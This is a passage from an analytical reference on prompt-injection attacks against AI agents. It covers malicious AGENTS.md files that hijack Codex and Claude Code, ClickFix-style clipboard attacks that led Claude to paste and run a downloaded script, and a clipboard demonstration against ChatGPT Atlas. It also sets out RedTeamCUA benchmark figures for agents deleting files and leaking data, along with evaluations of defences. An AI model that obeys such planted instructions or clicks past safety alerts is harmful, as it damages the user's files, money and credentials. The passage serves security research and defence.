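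Controlling the server also let them answer in place of the model and send the agent commands to run. Secondary reports differ slightly on how often the attack worked. KIberblick reports that the settings change succeeded in about half of attempts and that code ran within the same session in about a fifth. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* reports that code ran in about half of attempts, and within the same session in a fifth. The two accounts are consistent if an agent that had changed its settings would usually run the attacker's code once the user started another session.

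The 90% and 50% figures are not a fair comparison of the two products because the files differed in author, wording and goal. One file asked for a program to be run, and the other asked for a change of address. Weizman and Samet found Claude much harder to fool, but they describe their file as the attack that worked, which suggests that they tried others. The 50% applies only to the successful design.

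### Whether there is anything to patch

Weizman and Samet write that "there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch." They argue that an agent obeying the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed, just as a browser is when it displays a phishing page. They blame the circumstances, in which the web can write to a folder that the agent trusts as if the user had filled it.

The argument is correct that no single programming error explains both tests. If vendors stopped agents from loading instruction files, they would also remove a feature that many developers rely on. But the browser comparison weakens the conclusion. A browser that displays a phishing page is working as designed, and browser makers still added warnings for known phishing sites, so vendors can change a design even when there is no bug to repair.

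Forever Security has a commercial interest in this question too. If vendors cannot fix the problem, customers have more reason to buy a product that watches their agents. KIberblick points out that the company's post is partly advertising and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

OpenAI has already limited what a project's settings file can do in Codex. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, as of May 2026, Codex ignores the file unless the user has trusted the project, and even then the file cannot redirect the user's credentials to another server. The Claude Code test depended on such a redirection, made in the project's own settings. Anthropic could adopt a similar rule and still let companies set up genuine gateways in each user's personal settings, as OpenAI does.

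OpenAI's rule did not stop the attack on Codex because the planted file led the agent to change the settings for the whole computer, which load whether or not the user trusts the current project. OpenAI could have the harness require a person's approval for any change to those settings, so that instructions in a document could not make the model skip this step. It could also fix the sandbox bypass. Neither change would prevent Codex from reading instruction files.

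Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes a February 2026 report about this kind of lasting approval in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. All three companies closed the report without a fix, and Google marked it "Won't Fix".

Lasting approval makes some sense for a project folder, which its owner expects to change little. In Downloads, an approval from March would cover a file that arrives in October. An agent could instead ask again whenever an instruction file is new or has changed, or never treat Downloads as trusted. Both would occasionally interrupt the user, and people who see many such questions may stop reading them.

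Another defence would be for the agent to check for the mark that Windows and macOS attach to files downloaded by a browser. The operating systems use this mark to decide when to warn about a program, but text files can carry it too. The agent could ignore a marked instruction file or show it to the user first. According to OpenAI's description, Codex loads a file based on its name, location and size, regardless of where it came from.

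This check would address the delivery route Forever Security demonstrated, and it would probably inconvenience few developers, because the usual tools for copying a code project do not add the mark. It would miss a file written by software on the machine, as in NVIDIA's case, and it could miss files unpacked from an archive, because some unpacking programs drop the mark. Broader labels that record where data came from have similar gaps.

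Requiring approval before installation would help only if it covered the step that triggers the installation. In the Codex test, the package was installed as a side effect of starting a tool server, so a check limited to ordinary installation requests could have missed it. Claude Code normally asks a person before making the kind of settings change the researchers requested, and KIberblick credits this with stopping the attack in half of the attempts. Markovic reports that Claude also often refuses changes that look wrong. The 50% figure combines the effects of approval requests and refusals, so it does not show how much protection came from the approval requests or how an ordinary employee would have answered them.

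Vendors have patched closely related flaws, which closed particular routes of attack, but attackers have found similar ones. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had released three patches in six months for attacks that plant settings files in a project. The same article described a newer attack that used an ordinary text file and did not trigger Claude Code's folder warning. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* covers a different attack, through project folders that people share as files. Claude Code, Cursor and Goose had been patched before the researchers published, but Codex and three other agents were still vulnerable. A second method still worked on Claude Code after its patch.

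Browser makers could also help by asking users before saving the file, as Brave already does. For now, users have to do most of the work. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both advise people to start agents in a project's own folder. Anyone whose agent has already followed such a file also needs to remove the altered settings and replace the login tokens, because a stolen token keeps working after the file is gone.

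*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* had found no public response to the research from either company as of 2 November 2026. Anthropic's change in September increased the number of files whose instructions Claude Code follows. An attacker can now target users of both agents by putting instructions for each in a single AGENTS.md.

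## Clipboard text that the agent pastes without seeing it

Clipboard text can do harm even if the model never reads it, because the agent copies and pastes it using clicks and keystrokes that do not contain the text. This differs from an instruction file, which can mislead an agent only if the model reads it.

### How text gets on and off the clipboard

The clipboard is a temporary store that the programs on a desktop share. The program in use replaces the clipboard's contents when someone copies, and the receiving program reads them when someone pastes. On a Mac, a background service handles the exchange, as Wardle found in *No Paste for You!* (2026) by running Apple's security software in a debugger.

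Writing to the clipboard usually changes nothing on the screen, except perhaps for a brief notice that the copy succeeded, so the next screenshot doesn't include the copied text. An agent that reads the page's text instead of its image doesn't see the copied text either, because the clipboard is not part of the page. The model has a record of clicking a copy button, but only the button's label and the text beside it indicate what the click copied.

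A web page's copy button can put text on the clipboard that differs from what the page displays, because the site's own code supplies that text. Privacy Guides' *macOS 26.4 Brings New Terminal Security Feature to Stop Malicious Commands* (2026) warns that this can deceive even experienced users of a terminal, the window in which people type commands to the operating system.

The model usually can't read the text until the agent has pasted it and taken another screenshot. The agent can still correct a wrong entry in a spreadsheet then, but in a terminal it may be too late. A person can often read a pasted command before running it, whereas an agent that sends its actions as a batch could paste a command and run it before the next screenshot.

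### ClickFix, the version aimed at people

Criminals already use this gap against people in a fraud called ClickFix. A web page claims that something is broken, or that the visitor must prove they are human. When the visitor clicks a button, the page puts a command on the clipboard and shows instructions to open a terminal or a similar system window, paste and press Enter. University of Florida's *ClickFix Attacks* notes that the instructions often list only the keys to press, so the visitor may not realise they are pasting anything. In one of its examples, the page shows a harmless-looking line beside a button that copies a different one.

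The fraud works without a flaw in the browser or the operating system. Wardle points out that it bypasses the checks macOS applies to downloaded programs, because the user runs the command. The planted AGENTS.md file also bypassed these checks.

ClickFix is common, though its share of attacks depends on what researchers count. It made up 47% of the cases in which Microsoft's Defender Experts service looked at how intruders first got in, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026). The Hacker News dates this figure to 2025, but the annual report behind it covers July 2024 to June 2025, according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025).

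Microsoft reports that its incident response team, working from a different set of cases, traced 28% of breaches to phishing or social engineering of any kind. ClickFix is one form of social engineering, so it cannot account for 47% of those breaches. The 47% figure comes from one monitoring service's cases and is not ClickFix's share of all attacks.

Other measurements also show that ClickFix grew quickly. According to Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning*, the security company ESET found that ClickFix attacks rose by over 500% between January and June 2025, by which point only phishing was more common. In August 2025, Microsoft described campaigns that targeted thousands of devices every day, but did not say how many attempts succeeded. The security company CTM360 has since counted 17,000 web addresses linked to ClickFix. Microsoft (2026) still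 lists ClickFix-style deception as a heavily used way into organisations.

These figures describe attacks on people and don't count agents separately. They do show that an agent browsing the web could come across such a page even if nobody built it to target agents.

### The same fraud aimed at Claude

Security researcher Johann Rehberger tested how an agent would respond. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and controlled a Linux desktop through the screen. Rehberger presented the result at a workshop in San Francisco on 15 May 2025 and described it in *AI ClickFix*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

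Rehberger's web page imitated the checks that websites use to keep out automated visitors. When Claude clicked a button, the page's code wrote a command to the clipboard and displayed further instructions. Claude followed them: it opened a terminal, pasted the command and ran it. The command fetched a script from Rehberger's site and executed it. Claude then returned to the page and clicked to finish. A real attacker could then have let it continue to the content it came for.

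This attack is an action chain across two programs. The browser supplied the command, and the terminal ran it after instructions on the page led the model to paste it there. The model received those instructions, so the attack still involved indirect prompt injection. However, it did not receive the command with them, and the command was the part most likely to look dangerous.

Rehberger writes that the attack reproduced well and that Claude rarely refused. Rewording the page reduced refusals further. He doesn't give a success rate or the number of attempts, so his results can't be compared with the percentages in *LivePI* or *APEX-Harm*. They do show that the whole chain could work more than once on a leading model of the time.

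Rehberger also tried a version without the clipboard. The page displayed the command as ordinary text and asked Claude to type it into the terminal. This worked "also pretty well", even though the model had to read the command to type it. So the attack did not need to hide the command to succeed against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hiding it might matter more against a newer model that recognises dangerous commands, because the model cannot recognise a command it hasn't received. Testing this would require running both versions many times on the same model and comparing their success rates, which Rehberger did not do.

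Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, and the products built around the models have also changed. When controlling the screen, Codex is barred from using terminals and Claude Code is barred from clicking in browsers, and either restriction would break Rehberger's chain. Both products can run commands through a separate tool, but there the model usually has to write out the command, so it must already have the text. These restrictions are more reassuring than better refusals would be, because an attacker can't remove them by rewording a web page. But they apply only to those products in that mode, and an agent with full control of the screen could still follow the page's instructions.

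### A changed clipboard in ChatGPT Atlas

The user can also be the one who pastes the text. OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Android Authority's *OpenAI's Atlas browser has a security flaw* (2025) describes an attack on it that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator showed in a video within days of the release. Pliny had altered a website of his own so that clicking any button put a phishing link on the clipboard. If the agent clicked a button there during a task, the link replaced whatever the user had copied.

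The harm would come later, when the user pasted the clipboard text. In Pliny's example, the user opens a new tab and pastes what they think is their own link into the address bar, which takes them to a fake site that asks for a password. By then the agent may have finished its task correctly, and the user has no obvious reason to connect the fake site with that task.

According to Pliny, OpenAI had trained the agent to recognise prompt injections in the text it receives, but the text that the button copies is in the site's code, so the agent had "zero awareness" of it. Such training does have this limit, because the page contained no instruction that the agent could have refused, and clicking a button is a normal part of browsing.

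The attack fails if the user copies something new before pasting, or notices that the address is unfamiliar. The video shows that an agent's click can change the user's clipboard, but it doesn't measure how often users would then paste the link and enter a password. Websites could already change the clipboard when a person clicked a button. An agent makes the change harder to notice because it may click many buttons on sites the user never looks at.

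### Instructions to paste and silent substitution

Rehberger's demonstration gave the model a warning sign that Pliny's did not. Rehberger's page openly told the agent to paste into a terminal, which is an odd way to pass a website's check. A model could refuse for that reason alone, without knowing what was on the clipboard.

In a third form of the attack, the text the agent copies differs from the text on the screen. Suppose the bookkeeper from the earlier example asks the agent to pay a supplier, and the supplier's web page displays an account number with a copy button beside it. An attacker who controls the page could make the button copy the attacker's account number instead. The agent would copy and paste as the bookkeeper intended, but the payment would go to the attacker.

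| | Rehberger's page | Atlas demonstration | Substituted account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible instruction to paste | Yes | No | No |
| Who pastes | The agent | The user | The agent |
| Last chance to notice | Before the command runs | Before the user opens the link | Before the agent sends the payment |
| Evidence | A demonstration that reproduced well | A video | An invented example |

In the invented case, the attack works without persuading the model of anything. A filter that searches for suspicious instructions would find none, since an account number is ordinary data, and training the model to ignore instructions in web pages would not help. The agent could catch the substitution by comparing the number in the payment form with the one on the supplier's page after pasting. But an attacker who controls the page could display the wrong number there too. The clipboard is most useful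 to the attacker when a person, or another check, has already approved the displayed number.

### The shortage of measurements

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate attacks on agents such as OpenClaw in *AutoRedClaw*, a test published in October 2026, and sorted the attacks into 12 strategies. One strategy, "Clipboard and Dataflow Confusion", covers attacks in which copying or otherwise transferring data sends information to the wrong place or carries hidden content along with the visible data. The definition also includes uploads, automatic form filling and file selection.

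Each step can be legitimate on its own, and the error lies in the relationship between the source, the data and the destination. For example, the agent may paste a substituted account number that doesn't match what the source displayed, or it may paste the user's private text into a public form.

The study doesn't show how often clipboard attacks work. Li and colleagues chart success rates by strategy for five harnesses, but they state no separate figure for the strategy that includes clipboard attacks, and they discuss only two other strategies from the chart. A separate figure would also count uploads and the other attacks grouped with the clipboard. The final test set has 330 cases, so an even split would put about 28 in each strategy, and only some of those would use the clipboard.

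It is also unclear how many cases involve a real system clipboard. Li and colleagues built their test environments from files and web pages, which the agents reached through file tools, shell tools and a browser. They told the generating model to use only mechanisms the environment supported. A case in this category could therefore involve uploading the wrong file without any copying or pasting.

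*AutoRedClaw* appears to be the only measured study of agents that names the clipboard, so the evidence on this route consists mostly of demonstrations. Some work with similar names concerns other attacks. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* calls its subject the ClickFix of the agentic era, but it describes agents obeying ordinary content and mentions no clipboard step. CyberInsider reports on PromptFix, which the security company Guardio tested on Perplexity's Comet browser along with a fake shop and a phishing page. Comet often carried out unsafe actions without asking the user. The tests show that scams can work on agents, but not what an agent does with text it has copied without reading.

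Without measurements, nobody can say whether these attacks succeed against current models in 1% of attempts or 50%, or whether a particular defence reduces the rate.

### Reading the clipboard before pasting

The simplest defence is for the harness to read the clipboard and give the text to the model before any paste. The model could then refuse a dangerous command, or notice that an account number differs from the one on the page. This would remove the attacker's main advantage, but it would add a step to each paste.

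If the harness shows the model the clipboard text and pastes from the clipboard a moment later, another program may have changed the contents in between. The harness could avoid this by saving the text the model examined and pasting that copy.

A model can read the text and still misjudge it. In Rehberger's version with a visible command, Claude could read the text and typed it anyway. Attackers also disguise commands, so the model might not be able to tell what the text would do. A harness could block pasting into a terminal unless the model can explain the text, though this would sometimes prevent legitimate work.

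The check creates two new risks. The attacker's text now enters the model's context, where it can act as an ordinary prompt injection. People also copy passwords and private messages, and a harness that read the clipboard before every paste would send these to the model's provider. The harness could limit this exposure by reading only text that the agent copied during the task. For a password, it could compare the source and destination without sending the text to the model.

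None of this protects the user in the Atlas case, because the user pastes outside the agent's control. The harness could instead save the user's clipboard before a task and restore it afterwards. A separate clipboard for the agent would be better, since the user could then keep copying and pasting while the agent worked.

### Recording where the text came from

A harness could also use provenance, a record of where the text came from and who could have changed it. It could then let the agent paste text from the user's own document into a terminal, but require approval for text from a web page.

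Apple has already built part of such a record into macOS. Wardle found that version 26.4 reports each paste to Apple's security software before the paste takes effect. The report includes the source program, the destination program and the text, and the security software can block the paste. Wardle confirmed this by running a monitor he wrote on a virtual machine with some of Apple's protections turned off. The monitor received reports for all pastes, including a simulated ClickFix command copied from Safari to Terminal.

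Apple reserves these reports for its own software. Wardle objects, and he has a stake because he develops BlockBlock, a free security tool that could use them. BlockBlock instead watches for the paste keyboard shortcut, a method he considers less than ideal. The same restriction would keep agent makers from using the reports.

The record would also be too coarse for some attacks. It lists Safari as the source whether the text came from a bank's website or an attacker's. In the Atlas example, the text goes from a web page to the address bar of the same browser, so a rule about pasting from browsers into terminals would not apply. If the agent pastes the text into a notes program and then copies it from there, the record would list the notes program as the source.

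A harness could keep a more useful record for its own agent because it performs every click. After each one, it can check whether the clipboard changed and note which website was open. An unexpected change after a click on an ordinary button would reveal an attack like Pliny's before the user pasted anything. The harness could do this without Apple's help, although another program that changed the clipboard at the same moment could make the record inaccurate.

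### Whether paste warnings cover agents

In March 2026, Apple added a warning to macOS 26.4 for people who paste into Terminal, and it explained the warning in a support document in June, according to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026). In the alert, Apple tells users that the Mac has blocked a possibly harmful paste and that scammers often give instructions to paste such text through websites, chat agents, apps, files or phone calls.

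Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* describes two alerts. The first appears when someone who isn't a regular Terminal user pastes in a command copied from a source such as a website, chat agent or email program. The user can override it by choosing "Paste Anyway". The second appears when macOS detects known malware, and Apple describes no way to override it.

When the first alert was new, AppleInsider could not reproduce it. Apple's later explanation may account for this, if the testers used Terminal often.

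Apple mentions chat agents as a source of bad commands but does not say what happens when an agent pastes one. Wardle's monitor received every paste, which suggests that an agent's paste through the normal clipboard would go through the same check, but neither he nor Apple describes a test with an agent.

Even if the check applies, the first alert may not appear for many people who use agents, because Apple aims it at people who don't often work in Terminal, as many developers do. An agent's own use of Terminal might also make its owner look like a regular Terminal user, depending on how macOS measures that.

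If the alert does appear, an agent that controls the screen may be able to dismiss it. The model receives a screenshot showing both the warning and the button to continue. It might heed the warning and stop, or it might click the button to finish the task, especially if the attacker had written on the page that an alert would appear. Apple could prevent this by making the alert ignore clicks that come from software, and a harness could pause whenever such an alert appears and let the user decide.

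The paste warning does not catch commands that an agent types, as Claude did with the command from the page in Rehberger's other version. It also misses commands that an agent runs through a shell tool. Apple's alerts for malicious scripts might still stop known malware in these cases, but a newly written command would not match anything known.

The fraud is also moving to places that a Terminal warning doesn't cover. In September 2026, *ClickFix moves into the browser* (Gallagher, 2026) described a campaign that steals cryptocurrency by inserting malicious code into the victim's browser session. A defence built around the terminal would probably miss it, as it would miss Pliny's phishing link.

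Rehberger recommends isolating the machine, restricting its network access and monitoring what it does, to limit the damage a bad command can do. These measures work whether the agent pasted the command or typed it. But he warns that an isolated machine may still hold passwords, access keys or source code, which a command running there can read. Network restrictions then have to stop the command from sending them out, which is difficult if the agent needs the web for its work.

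## From a web page to local files and back: the RedTeamCUA tests

In Rehberger's ClickFix test, text on a web page led an agent to run a command on the desktop, but he did not measure how often this worked. Liao and colleagues built *RedTeamCUA* to measure action chains that begin on a website and end in harm to the user's files and system. They also recorded where failed attacks stopped, which matters as much as the success rates.

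### A desktop joined to three websites

The test bed combines a virtual Ubuntu Linux desktop with copies of three websites. The desktop comes from OSWorld, a common test of how well agents operate a computer, and has a terminal, a file manager and a browser. The websites are a forum similar to Reddit, the workplace chat service RocketChat and the file-sharing service ownCloud.

OSWorld alone gives the browser access to the live internet, so an agent that obeyed an attacker could publish data or damage a real site. In the joined version, the agent can only post to a copy of a site. The researchers can also restore the desktop from a saved snapshot, so files deleted in one run don't affect the next.

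Scripts write the attacker's text directly into the websites' databases as a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file, never as a pop-up or a change to the page's design.

The test set, RTC-Bench, combines nine user requests with 24 attacker goals. In every request, the agent has to learn something from a website and then act on the computer. For example, it installs a package described in a forum post, or asks an IT specialist in the chat how to change the default text editor and then changes it. Each website appears in three of the nine requests.

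| Harm | Attacker goals | Example | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data leaves the computer | 5 | Send the user's contacts file | Web to desktop to web |
| Someone alters or destroys data | 14 | Delete a bank statement | Web to desktop |
| The computer or a service stops working properly | 5 | Fill the disk with junk files | Web to desktop |

Each of the 216 combinations has four variants, because the user's request is either general or specific and the attacker writes either in plain language or in code. This gives 864 cases.

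The attacker's text always presented the harmful step as a requirement for the user's task and then gave correct instructions for that task. An agent that followed all of it would therefore also do what the user wanted.

The harness's standing instructions gave every agent the administrator password and permission to use it. This is convenient for installing software, but it also let an agent that followed the attacker's instructions delete protected system files.

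### How often the attacks worked

GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the attacker's text, which left its resistance to the attack untested. For the main experiment, Liao and colleagues therefore started each agent on that page. They ran each case three times, with a limit of 10 steps per run.

| Agent | Success in at least one of three runs | Success in all three | Average success per run | Attempt rate |
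|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 42.3% | 54% | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.9% | 21.6% | 32% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 31.2% | 11.8% | 21% | 74.4% |
| Operator, with every check approved | 30.9% | 6.0% | 18% | 47.8% |
| Operator | 7.6% | 0.1% | 3% | 14.1% |

The per-run averages are this reference's calculation. Liao and colleagues published the share of cases in which the attack worked at least once, at least twice and all three times, and the mean of those three shares is the average success rate per run. (The percentages fit about 834 cases rather than 864, too small a difference to affect the ranking.)

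Counting a case as a success if any run succeeds raises the attack success rate for every agent, especially Operator, whose rate is 7.6% by that count but about 3% per run. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the difference is proportionally smaller because attacks tended to succeed repeatedly in the same cases. If every case had the same 32% chance on each independent run, the attack would have worked at least once in about 69% of cases, but it did so in only 43%. In half of those cases it worked all three times, so an attacker who found such a combination of request and attack could rely on it.

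### Thefts that agents began but did not finish

No agent sent a local file to the attacker through the file-sharing service. But every agent attempted these thefts in 43% to 73% of cases, except Operator with its checks, which attempted them in 20%. Theft through the forum also never succeeded, although GPT-4o attempted it in 88% of cases.

Theft through the chat service succeeded in 8% to 33% of cases for the same agents and in 3% for Operator with its checks. Sending a file's contents by chat takes fewer steps, because the agent is already in a conversation with the recipient. On the file-sharing site, it has to find the local file, return to the browser and upload the file or create a document with its contents. Deleting or altering data is easier still, often taking a single command. GPT-4o did so in more than 90% of cases on all three sites.

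Liao and colleagues attribute the gap between attempts and successes to the agents' limited skill, but the 10-step limit may also explain much of it. They had checked that the agents could finish the user's tasks without an attack. But the attacker's goal added work, and a theft that needed 15 steps would have failed however skilled the agent was.

Comparing the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that the limit mattered. The computer-use version attempted more attacks than the ordinary version (74% against 64%) but completed fewer (31% against 41%). It performed one action per step, such as a click, while the ordinary version could combine several. Liao and colleagues use the same difference to explain why the computer-use agents finished fewer of the users' tasks under attack. Another model also had to translate the computer-use agents' actions into desktop commands, which could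 have introduced errors.

The attempt rate may also be too high. GPT-4o judged the attempts from the agents' output and was told to count agents even if they showed only an intention to pursue the attacker's goal, so some of them may have been far from stealing anything.

The zero success rate therefore doesn't show that ownCloud protected the files, and the attempt rate doesn't predict how many files a better agent would steal. Running the same cases with a limit of 50 steps would help separate failures caused by lack of skill from those caused by running out of steps.

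### Asking for advice instead of action

The agents carried out the attack more often when the user's request was general than when it was specific. The rates were 47.5% and 38.5% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 41.4% and 21.1% for Operator with its checks always approved.

Liao and colleagues also tried requests that only asked the agent to find the right command and report it to the user. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never carried out the attack, Operator did so in 1.4% of cases (again with every check approved), and GPT-4o still did so in 37%. These trials used only attacks written in plain language.

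The to-do list in *LivePI* suggested that an attack works better when it resembles the user's task. These trials are better evidence of this, because the user's request changed while the websites and the attacker's goals stayed the same. A harmful "requirement" for installing a package has little relevance if the user hasn't asked the agent to install anything.

Asking the agent only for advice does not remove all the danger, because the agent may include the harmful command in its answer and the user may then run it. But the user can at least read the command first.

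### Starting from the beginning

An agent in ordinary use has to find the attacker's page by itself. Liao and colleagues therefore took the 50 cases with the highest success rates across agents and ran them from the start of the task, with a limit of 50 steps. They read each run to determine how it ended.

The attack succeeded in 50% of cases on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A later version of the paper added results for Claude Opus 4.5 (83%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (50%). In the abstract of their conference paper, Liao and colleagues give 50% as the highest end-to-end rate.

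For an attack to succeed, the agent must reach the injected text, adopt its goal and complete that goal. The success rate is therefore the product of three fractions:

$$\text{success} = \frac{\text{reached}}{\text{all cases}} \times \frac{\text{adopted}}{\text{reached}} \times \frac{\text{completed}}{\text{adopted}}$$

The following breakdown is this reference's calculation from Liao and colleagues' outcome counts. An agent counts as having "reached" the injection unless it failed to navigate there, and as having "adopted" the goal unless it ignored or detected the injection.

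| Agent | Reached the injection | Adopted its goal | Completed it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35/50 (70%) | 32/35 (91%) | 25/32 (78%) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39/50 (78%) | 30/39 (77%) | 24/30 (80%) | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44/46 (96%) | 39/44 (89%) | 38/39 (97%) | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50/50 (100%) | 25/50 (50%) | 25/25 (100%) | 50% |
| Operator, with every check approved | 39/50 (78%) | 23/39 (59%) | 21/23 (91%) | 42% |

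Attacks succeeded equally often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, but for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted nearly every attack it reached, but it often failed to reach the injection or to complete the attack. If it had adopted attacks at the same rate but always reached the injection and completed every attack it adopted, 91% would have succeeded. Opus 4.6 always reached the injection and completed every attack it adopted. In its other 25 cases, the attack failed because the model recognised the injection.

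The rise from 50% to 83% between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 came almost entirely from greater skill. Their adoption rates were 91% and 89%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few cases. Opus 4.6 was about as skilled as Opus 4.5 but adopted only half of the attacks. A developer who looked only at the totals would miss that resistance did not improve up to Opus 4.5 and then improved greatly with Opus 4.6.

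The calculation has limits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have adopted attacks at a different rate in the 15 cases where it never reached the page. An agent that "ignored" an injection may have deliberately disregarded it or not noticed it. Four cases are missing for Opus 4.5, so its success rate over all 50 could be anywhere from 76% to 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose reported success rate is 60%, doesn't fit the calculation. Its recorded outcomes add up to 47, and ten of those runs stopped suddenly, so it is unclear where they belong in the chain.

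Many victims would also have had no obvious reason to suspect an attack. In the end-to-end runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Operator, the agent still finished the user's task whenever the attack succeeded. A user who checked only whether the package was installed would have found that it was.

### What Operator's checks contributed

Operator, OpenAI's earlier agent, could pause to ask the user to confirm an important action, or when a safety check detected a possible prompt injection. Liao and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the safety check was triggered or if Operator asked for confirmation while pursuing the attacker's goal. They assumed that the user would notice the problem and refuse. They also ran a version in which the user approved everything.

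The checks reduced the attack success rate from 30.9% to 7.6% in the main experiment and from 42% to 10% (five of 50 runs) in the end-to-end test. Most of the reduction came from the safety check, which stopped 30 of the end-to-end runs, while confirmation requests stopped only three.

These pairs of figures describe a user who always responds correctly and one who always clicks "approve". Real users probably fall between them.

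The safety checks may also have interrupted Operator in some runs where it would have ignored the attack anyway. They stopped 33 runs, whereas Operator adopted the attacker's goal in only 23 runs when the user approved everything. The comparison is rough because these were separate runs. Some unnecessary interruptions are reasonable on a malicious page, but judging the checks as a product feature would also require knowing how often they interrupt work on harmless pages.

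### Four added defences and a later one

Liao and colleagues tested four more defences on the same 50 high-risk cases, this time starting on the attacker's page:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2, Meta's text filter | Detected none of the injections |
| PromptArmor, which asks a language model to look for injections | Detected 2% to 30%, depending on the model and input |
| A warning in the agent's standing instructions | Cut attack success by nearly half, but left it near 50% |
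| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions | Attempted 52% of attacks and completed 32% |

PromptGuard did even worse on RTC-Bench than on Thienpreecha and Subramanian's hidden PDF text. The attacker's request looks like a step in an installation guide, so a filter trained mainly on obvious attempts to override a model's rules has little to detect.

PromptArmor's detection rate depended on both the detector model and the type of input. With GPT-4o as the detector, it found 30% of injections in screenshots and 8% in text. With GPT-4.1, it found 2% in screenshots and 28% in text. A developer would therefore have to test the exact combination of model and input.

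Agents were warned that web pages might contain malicious instructions and told to keep to the user's request. This was the easiest defence to add, and it helped considerably. But the attacker had presented the harmful step as part of the user's request, so an agent could be misled even while trying to follow the warning.

The 32% success rate of attacks on SecAlign overstates the model's safety. It finished only 68% of users' ordinary tasks, so some attacks probably failed because it lacked the skill to carry them out. Its attempt rate is a better measure of its resistance. There are no results for the same model before its special training, so it is impossible to tell how much that training helped.

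Liao and colleagues also tried giving agents a text description of the screen along with the screenshot, on the wider set of cases. This reduced attack success from 31% to 16% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 43% to 39% for that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They suggest that text makes injections easier to recognise. However, the agents also completed fewer of the users' tasks, falling from 77% to 67% and from 96% to 84%, so attacks may have succeeded less often because the agents got less done. Zhang and colleagues found that models follow injected text more readily than the same words in an image, but they tested the two forms separately, not together.

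The later paper *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *RedTeamCUA*, describes a defence called DeAction. Before the agent performs an action, DeAction checks whether it serves the user's request. A quick check approves actions that clearly do. For the rest, a language model looks for injections on the screen, predicts what the action would do and compares this with the request. If the action fails, DeAction sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can then propose another action.

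Ning and colleagues report that DeAction reduced attack success on RedTeamCUA cases by more than 90%, with no loss of performance on ordinary OSWorld tasks. On a separate set of 2,264 human-labelled actions, the best version caught 77% of the actions that strayed from the user's request, and about 10% of its alarms were false. Attack success can fall by more than the share of bad actions caught because a chain may contain several harmful steps, and blocking one can be enough to stop the attack.

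DeAction has an advantage over a page filter because it doesn't need to recognise the attacker's wording. Deleting a bank statement doesn't help install a package, whatever explanation appears on the page. An attacker's best response would be to choose a harmful action that looks necessary for the task, and a package installation offers many of those.

### Chosen cases and newer models

The 83% and 50% rates come from high-risk cases, which Liao and colleagues chose because attacks had already worked there. The rates are therefore not estimates of how Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 would perform on all 864 cases. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, drew 50 forum cases at random. The original attack text succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 16% of these, compared with 50% of the high-risk cases.

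How the cases were selected probably explains much of this difference, although the random cases came only from the forum. Xiong and colleagues also counted an attack only if the agent completed the user's task.

The way cases were selected also limits what we can learn about theft from the end-to-end test. It used the 50 cases with the highest success rates, which are unlikely to include file theft through ownCloud or the forum because no agent had managed it. The more skilful Opus models therefore probably never faced those cases in this test.

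The attacker in RTC-Bench guesses the user's request correctly in every case and also names exact files, so even a random sample of the tests would overstate the danger of an ordinary web page. Liao and colleagues reply that common names such as "contacts" will match some users' files, and that system files exist on every machine. This is a fair argument that the threat is real, since an attacker can post the same comment in many places and needs only a few matches, but the success rate per visit is still unknown. The test pages were also unusually tidy, with one injection each and no unrelated chat messages to distract the agent.

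Most of the agents in the original study are now old. On the random forum cases, Xiong and colleagues found that the original attack text succeeded in 4% of cases on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the attacker could adapt the text over up to ten attempts per case, success rose to 24% and 28%, and reached 54% on Opus 4.6. Part of the apparent progress is therefore resistance to one pattern that developers have been able to study since 2025.

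Bai, Bai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-CUA*, report results for newer models on all three websites. They built one of the models, Qwen-CUA, at the Chinese company Alibaba. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of user tasks completed:

| Model | ownCloud | RocketChat | Forum | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.7% / 97.9% | 0.0% / 48.3% | 1.4% / 95.8% | 0.7% / 80.7% |
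| GPT-5.5 | 37.2% / 100.0% | 4.2% / 31.2% | 5.6% / 95.8% | 15.6% / 75.7% |
| Qwen-CUA | 27.1% / 94.8% | 7.6% / 32.6% | 14.6% / 94.4% | 16.4% / 74.0% |
| Qwen3.7 | 50.3% / 93.1% | 24.7% / 28.8% | 34.7% / 89.6% | 36.6% / 70.5% |

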